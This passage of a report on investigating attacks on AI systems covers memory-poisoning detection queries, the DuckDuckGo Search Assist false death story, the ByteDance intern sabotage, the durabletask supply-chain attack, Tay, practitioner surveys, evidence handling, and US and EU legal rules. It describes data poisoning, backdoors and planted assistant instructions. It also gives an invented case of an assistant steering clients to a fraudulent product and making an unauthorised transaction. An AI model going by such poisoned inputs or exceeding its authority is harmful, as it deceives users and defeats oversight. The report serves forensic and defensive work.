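Microsoft published search queries that other organisations can run on their own logs. The queries look for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite", and one of them lists the users who clicked. They are easy to run, but Microsoft doesn't report their precision or recall. They would flag a link asking an assistant to help a student remember French verbs and miss an instruction to "always prefer" a company. They also cover at most 30 days, and a planted memory can last longer, so an investigator needs to check the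 assistant's saved memories as well as the logs.

### A false news story in a search answer

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The claim came from Search Assist, a feature that writes short answers from web pages. According to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the answer cited a false article from "WKNA49" and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and corrected the result.

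The source was easy to find because Search Assist answers always link to one or two web pages, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages. News reports connected the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members write misinformation for AI systems to pick up. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a favourite joke there was that Vance had died of rabies. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reported in August that the forum, which it calls r/poison, had 46,000 followers.

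Accounts differ on how the story got into the answer. Dellinger blames both the campaign and the AI's tendency to invent connections between its sources. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, seems to partly blame poisoned training data. The answer linked to the false article, so a retrieved page is the more likely cause. But the link doesn't prove this, since the answer also cited an ABC report unrelated to the claim.

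DuckDuckGo could settle this with the removal test for retrieved documents. It would rerun the question without the false article, and then without any retrieved pages. DuckDuckGo uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Dellinger, but the test doesn't require access to a model's parameters. DuckDuckGo doesn't appear to have published such a test.

Linking the article to a forum doesn't identify its author. It is also unclear whether the author wanted to fool a search engine or amuse other forum members.

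### Insiders and borrowed accounts

In October 2024, after rumours on Chinese social media, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance then sued him, alleging that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It is seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), legal expenses and a public apology.

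ByteDance says the tampering affected one research project and no official products. It called rumours of much larger losses "seriously exaggerated", and the former intern did not respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The South China Morning Post reported that a Beijing court accepted the case, but searches in English and Chinese found no judgment. The public account therefore comes mainly from the company.

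It is unclear from the coverage which records led ByteDance to the intern. The obvious candidates are the version history of the training code, which shows who changed each file and when, and the logs of who ran each job. Poison Forensics would not have been suitable, because it assumes the attacker does not tamper with the training process.

A June 2026 attack on durabletask, a Microsoft software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, was aimed at developers who use AI coding tools, not at a model. According to a forensic analysis by the security company StepSecurity, the attacker used a contributor's account to add configuration files to the project. These files ran the attacker's code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or a similar editor. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds.

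The project's history showed which change was malicious and which account made it. The same account linked the change to an earlier attack, in which the attacker skipped the project's normal release process and uploaded a package directly to PyPI, Python's public software library. That upload used a compromised publishing token, a credential that lets a program release new versions. The contributor who owned the account may therefore have been a victim. As with an adversarial example traced to a stolen model copy, the evidence identifies a credential, but investigators still have to find out who used it.

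### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in 2016. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) explains that Tay trained on its conversations as they happened and was posting harmful tweets within 24 hours because users had sent it similar ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) calls this a poisoning attack and notes that Microsoft suspended the bot.

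Tay tweeted in public, so anyone could notice the failure, but establishing the cause of a particular tweet is harder. A chatbot can repeat an insult because training on the insult changed the model, or because a user has just asked it to repeat the words, which is not poisoning. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the conversation logs and a record of when the model was updated. Neither paper describes such an investigation.

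### What practitioners report

Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. They questioned the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on these systems, so few could have investigated one.

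Based on the interviews, Kumar and colleagues listed open questions about forensics. They asked which evidence to examine after an attack, such as the model file, past queries, training data or hardware, and how to collect it when the model runs on a small device or another company's servers. They also asked how the usual methods for identifying an attacker would apply to machine learning. The sample included no startups and consisted mostly of organisations in security-sensitive fields, so the average company in 2020 was probably no better prepared.

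In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously to find out how often attacks happen. They recruited participants from personal contacts and online machine learning communities. Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system or workflow, but their descriptions suggest that the number of attacks on machine learning was much lower.

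| What the 24 described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five machine learning cases are uncertain. Two of the three evasion cases were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job seekers gaming a recruitment system. One of the two poisoning reports was vague, and the other described a partner company's employees who felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

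Another respondent described a model that got worse because one family of malware was too common in its training data. A badly configured filter had caused the imbalance, which looked like poisoning. A traceback tool might have found the right files and still left the investigator with the wrong explanation.

The survey may overstate or understate the true rate. Some people declined to take part because they had never come across the subject, and one declined because of confidentiality. Respondents can also report only attacks that someone noticed.

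*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, helps explain the low numbers. It found that attackers often have less access to models and training data than academic studies assume. In the 2022 survey, too, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Developers who train on public web pages can take less reassurance from this, especially as about 250 documents were enough to poison the language models in Anthropic's experiments.

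The most recent survey found for this report, by Kakkad and colleagues, had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Participants with a security education were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning education had no significant link with concern. These results are at most suggestive given the small sample, and the survey measured concern rather than the ability to investigate attacks. There seems to be no recent large survey of how many companies could trace such an attack.

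### Ordinary records compared with model-based tools

Ordinary records help a great deal because AI systems are computer programs and leave traces in the same places as other programs, as *FALC* (2026) points out in a taxonomy of AI forensics. The table compares what these records and the model-based tools can contribute.

| Question | Ordinary records | Model-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed the code or data? | Version history and access logs identify an account | No help |
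| Which program made the attack? | Readable instructions or package names may reveal it | Classifiers can recognise methods like those they trained on |
| Which retrieved page caused the answer? | Citations and saved inputs give a short list | Rerunning the model without each page tests the list |
| Which training files caused the answer? | Provenance records show where files came from, not what they did | Removal tests and gradient scores can narrow the list |
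| Which person was responsible? | Accounts, payments and messages may show it | No help |

Of the five cases, DuckDuckGo's would most clearly have benefited from a model-based test. Traceback might also have helped with Tay, if Microsoft had wanted to know which users' messages changed the model. In the other cases, the important evidence was a link, a code change or an account.

Logs are much less useful when poison arrives through an ordinary channel. Suppose a developer's crawler collects 10 million web pages and 250 of them are poisoned. The log shows 10 million normal downloads, with no break-in or unusual account to distinguish the 250. A traceback tool could reduce these pages to a list short enough for people to check, and the log would then supply their web addresses. But the company that first notices a problem often cannot run the tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI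 Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that incidents are most often first noticed at companies that use someone else's model and hold its logs but not its parameters or training data.

### Why public cases are few

Companies have little reason to publicise an attack. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed this only in October, after rumours had spread. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that there is no secure, standard system for reporting AI incidents that involve sensitive data, and that the organisations expected to analyse incidents often lack the technical expertise. Many developers also keep records only briefly or not at all, so the evidence may be gone before anyone investigates.

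Other attacks probably go unnoticed. Banerjee, who writes about AI security policy, warns that poisoned training data can compromise a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100 and left almost no trace. This was a test, so it isn't evidence of how often criminals do the same.

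Attacks that are easier to notice and to trace with ordinary records probably make up a larger share of the public cases than of all attacks. Anyone can check whether the president is alive, or read a link that tells an assistant to trust a company. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant occasionally suggest one unsafe function would look like a common programming mistake, so people might not think to investigate it.

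## Standards of proof: access, custody of evidence and the courts

A list of suspect files may be good enough for repairing a model, but if the developer wants to sue the vendor, the list also has to withstand scrutiny from the vendor's experts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensics from ordinary debugging on this basis, since a forensic finding has to survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. Whether it does depends on the tool's accuracy, but also on which parts of the system the investigator could examine and who handled the evidence beforehand.

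### Access to the model, the logs or only the answers

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by how much access the investigator has. White-box access, which usually only the developer has, includes the model's parameters, training data and training records. Grey-box access, typical of a company that uses someone else's model, covers logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of the system's actions, but not the model itself. An outside regulator often starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Real cases don't always fit these categories. For example, an investigator may have the parameters but not the training data.

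They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant reads the firm's documents and customer histories and can carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the retrieval database, instructions hidden in a prompt, an update to the model or a weakness in the controls on transactions.

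| Investigator | Evidence they hold | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | parameters, fine-tuning data, training settings | data attribution links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples | high |
| Advice firm | prompts, documents, customer histories, logs of actions and policy checks | the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | medium |
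| Regulator | reported answers and whatever the firm hands over | the harmful behaviour is systematic, but could come from the model or from its inputs | low |

The confidence levels are the researchers' own judgement, not measured error rates, and each finding is open to doubt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that data attribution in large models indicates a possible cause but does not automatically prove it. The provider would have a stronger case if it also fine-tuned the model again without the suspect examples and the behaviour disappeared.

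The firm's test is also incomplete. A backdoor in the fine-tuned model might use words in the document as its trigger, in which case the attack needs both the model and the document. The firm should also rerun the original conversations without the document. The policy checks "ran as configured" but still let an unauthorised transaction through, so somebody needs to examine the configuration.

The regulator faces a more basic problem in finding out why the assistant recommends the product. It can train a substitute model to imitate the assistant's answers, but the substitute does not reproduce what caused them. An assistant that learned the recommendation from poisoned examples may give the same answers as one that read it in a document. To tell them apart, the regulator needs evidence from the firm or the provider, and there is no standard procedure for obtaining it.

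### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect evidence in order of how quickly it disappears, starting with working memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems.

| Order | Evidence | Chance of recovering it later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working values in the processor while the model answers | very low, because the next request may overwrite them |
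| 2 | The complete input, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | good only if the operator logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and calls to other programs | good only if someone was already recording |
| 4 | Memory of the computer running the system | possible in principle, but existing tools read it poorly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | good if logging was on |
| 6 | The retrieval database | good, but its contents change |
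| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory | good if the software keeps them |
| 8 | Parameters and training checkpoints | good for whoever holds the model |
| 9 | Training data and its history | good, but usually only for the developer |

The investigator should first collect the available evidence that will disappear soonest, even if evidence further down the table would prove more. For the misread stop sign, the evidence in the last two rows would settle a poisoning case, but an evasion case depends on the exact photograph that the car's camera took. Nobody knows at the start which kind of attack it was, so the investigator has to collect the photograph first.

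The most durable evidence is often the hardest for the victim to get. The advice firm can save its prompts and documents within minutes, but the provider holds the fine-tuning data that would explain the behaviour.

Saved evidence may also fail to reproduce the event, because a language model's answers vary. Suppose the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in one conversation out of five. There is about an 11% chance that the behaviour would not appear in any of ten reruns ($0.8^{10}$), and about a 1% chance that it would not appear in any of twenty. An expert who reports that the behaviour "did not recur" should say how many times they tried.

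A provider can also update or withdraw the model before anyone investigates. In the example, the regulator learns that this has already happened, so it can't check whether the model it examines is the one that misled the clients. The missing safeguard is what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a particular answer to the model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. The signed commitments that could protect UTrace against invented reports would provide part of this record, but they would have to be extended to cover the settings and documents.

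### Linking a flagged file to its supplier

Provenance records that connect a flagged file with its supplier usually start with hashes. Suppose that each of five vendors delivers 10,000 road-sign photographs. The vendor hashes every photograph, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one code remains:

$$h_{\text{parent}}=H\big(h_{\text{left}}\,\|\,h_{\text{right}}\big)$$

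The vendor signs this last code, and the developer stores it with the date. To prove later that a stickered photograph belonged to the delivery, the developer need only show the photograph and 14 hashes, one for each round of pairing. The vendor then cannot credibly deny delivering the photograph, nor can the developer add one of its own to the delivery afterwards.

The signature shows only that somebody with the vendor's signing key signed the file. An intruder could have added the file before the vendor hashed the delivery.

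The link also breaks easily when developers crop or resize photographs before training, because the altered file has a different hash. The developer therefore needs to log each processing step with the hash of the file before and after. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend hashing and signing the datasets and the model's parameters, saving the training checkpoints, and keeping an AI bill of materials, which lists the components of a system. A custody log adds who held each copy, when, and what they did with it. Pages from the public web usually have no supplier to sign them. A crawler can record the address, the time and a hash, which helps to show what the site contained at that moment but not who wrote it.

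These records prove only that the developer received a photograph. A training log can show that the model trained on it, although a dishonest developer may be able to forge one. Forgery is harder if the developer sends a hash of the log to an outside party as soon as training ends, because it then cannot replace the log without detection after an attack has exposed a particular photograph.

The outside party can then recompute a few randomly chosen steps. With 1% poison and 100 photographs per step, about 63% of the steps use at least one poisoned photograph ($1-0.99^{100}$). A developer who wanted to hide all the poison from the start would have to falsify that share of the log, and five random checks would include at least one falsified step more than 99% of the time. The outside party may still not notice the forgery, because the error it leaves may be small enough to pass as rounding.

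### Questions that existing techniques can answer

*FALC* ("Forensic AI Life Cycle") sorts the questions in an AI investigation by whether techniques familiar to any digital investigator, such as hashes and custody logs, can answer them. In it, Staeves and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages: governance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger product, deployment and use. They list the traces each stage leaves and pair them with the questions an investigator might ask.

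| Techniques needed | Examples of questions |
|---|---|
| Established | Where did the data come from? When did the abnormal behaviour first appear? Did somebody replace the model during deployment? |
| Adapted | What state was the data in on arrival? Did somebody change it during preparation? |
| New | How did the data affect the model? What is the model meant to do? Which user input led to the AI's action? |

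Of the 20 entries in their classification, six need only established techniques, three need adapted ones and eleven need new ones. Checking a large dataset for changes needs adapted techniques because people cannot inspect millions of samples and automatic anomaly detection is still too unreliable.

The central question of traceback, how data affected the finished model, falls in the group that needs new techniques. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since Poison Forensics and UTrace, which *FALC* does not cite, can both answer the narrower question of which data caused one known error. But success in a researcher's experiment is a lower standard than the one Staeves and colleagues have in mind. They object that methods for explaining a model's answers have unquantified uncertainty, which makes the results hard to defend in court.

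They also conclude that a model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether somebody introduced a property on purpose. Training relies largely on trying different settings and keeping whatever works, so an odd behaviour may be an accident that nobody noticed. Traces from the acquisition stage are more useful for judging a vendor's intentions. A price negotiation, a payment or a record that an employee opened and edited the photographs could show what the vendor knew.

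They advise starting with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and leaving the model itself until last. They applied the life cycle to one real case, a US federal investigation of a crash involving an automated car. Of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence, 26 came from governance and the other four from use. None came from data acquisition, data preparation or model development, so the case provides little evidence of how well the approach would work for poisoning.

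### Expert evidence in US courts

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, it rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable and the expert applied them reliably to the case. In its 1993 Daubert decision, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Judges weigh these factors together, and a method does not have to satisfy every one.

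Evidence from a method that passes is admissible, but it may still be too weak to win the case. In an ordinary civil claim, the developer has to show that its account is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In CodeTracer's tests with 20 poisoned files, most of the files it flagged were clean, so a flag alone doesn't prove that a particular file is poisoned, even by the civil standard.

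Agreed terminology can help an expert explain a method. The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning and evasion, to give the field a common language. But a shared vocabulary does not specify how an examiner should run a traceback or how many errors to tolerate.

### The stalled Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on a forensic tool. It is less clear whether the rule covers a technician who runs the tool and brings its list of suspects to court without knowing how the program works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the original wording applied Rule 702's tests to any "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments.

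Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's timeline. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the committee's chair, summarises the response. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

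In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It prepared a narrower version that would cover only artificial intelligence, require advance notice to the other side and ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a court could instead accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests. The committee above it also took no action in June.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not law and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Advisory Committee arranged to consult technical experts on 15 October, according to LexVisio (2026).

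This has limited importance for attack forensics because traceback is hard to explain without an expert, and Rule 702 applies to expert testimony. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that the existing rules are mostly adequate for AI evidence and that the main gap concerns witnesses who are not experts. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he would close it by treating an AI system's statements as hearsay, like a witness's report of what another person said. Courts generally exclude hearsay but have well-developed exceptions. The committee took a different view because cross-examination, the law's remedy for hearsay, is impossible with a program.

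The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which would matter if somebody invented the attack event. The party challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule could cover an insecure code suggestion that a language model wrote for a false report. It would probably not cover a training log in which a developer swapped one set of real photographs for another, since that doesn't require generative AI.

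The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, and that judges were still considering rule changes in mid-October.

### How Poison Forensics would fare

The explanatory note to the redrafted Rule 707 has no legal force, but it lists what a judge might want to know about a program: whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators have examined it and whether the other side has enough information to challenge it. Poison Forensics is a good tool to assess against this list and the Daubert points, because two rival research groups have also tested it.

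| Question | The expert's answer | The likely challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested it? | Its designers ran nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 attack events each | No test included an attempt to frame an innocent supplier |
| How often does it err? | At least 98.4% of flagged samples were poisoned in those tests | Precision was about 37% in a test by Jia and colleagues, and 4% to 16% in three code tests by Gao and colleagues |
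| Can the other side repeat the analysis? | The procedure and the code are available | Repeating it also requires the developer's model and all the training data |
| Does the field accept it? | Other researchers use it as a benchmark | They use it to show that their own tools do better |
| Do the tests resemble this case? | Several used photographs and visible triggers | None used this classifier, this data or this sticker |

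The other side would probably challenge the error rate most strongly. The expert could reply that Gao and colleagues applied the tool to code, which its designers never did, and may have run a lighter version of the search. Jia and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because their test data, like most road-sign collections, contained far more examples of some classes than of others.

The expert can answer this by validating the tool on the case at hand. They would take the developer's training set without the flagged photographs, plant a known backdoor in one vendor's share, train a new classifier and run the tool. Repeating this with different vendors and stickers would show how often it blames the wrong one. If the tool makes no false accusation in $n$ independent trials, the expert can be 95% confident that its error rate is below $f$ when

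$$(1-f)^n\le 0.05$$

Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a mistake, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. One search took Poison Forensics 11 minutes for a backdoor in CIFAR-10, so 299 searches would take about 55 hours on one machine, plus the time to train 299 classifiers. That is feasible for a small image model but not for a large language model. These trials would also test only for chance errors, not deliberate framing.

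An expert can avoid part of the challenge by using the tool only to find suspect photographs. The evidence in court would then be newly trained classifiers, some trained with those photographs and some without. If every classifier trained with them misclassifies the stickered sign and none of the others does, the court doesn't need to trust the clustering or the unlearning step. Because some attacks also need clean data, the expert should test suspicious and ordinary-looking photographs separately. The court can see visible stickers for itself, but it would have to rely much more on the expert if the poison were clean-label.

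CodeTracer could also be challenged because it relies by default on another company's language model. That company can withdraw the model, so the other side may be unable to repeat the analysis. The draft note also suggests that if nobody can explain how a program reached its result, the court should usually find it unreliable unless validation studies show a low rate of error. Poison Forensics has an advantage here because a judge can follow the idea of removing data and checking whether the attack still works.

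### Duties under the EU AI Act

US evidence rules apply once a dispute reaches court, whereas the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, though mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite several of its articles. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to trace how it functioned. Articles 18 and 19 deal with keeping the technical documentation and the logs. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, and Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident.

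Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be resistant to attack. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, but the article doesn't prescribe a traceback tool.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the main obligations for high-risk systems. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

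| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An investigator working in December 2026 therefore can't count on finding the logs that Article 12 will require. These duties won't cover some systems even after the new dates. The Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, but not general investment advice, so the firm in the invented case might have no duty to report under it.

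The car with the road-sign classifier falls under a separate exception. Motor vehicles are listed in Section B of the Act's first annex, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in products listed there (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). Those few do not include the articles on logging, resistance to attack and incident reporting, so any equivalent duties would have to come from vehicle law.

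Where the logging duty applies, a log of the system's operation can preserve an adversarial input or a planted instruction, which is often the first evidence to disappear. But it cannot show which vendor supplied a poisoned photograph, because that happened before the system went into operation.
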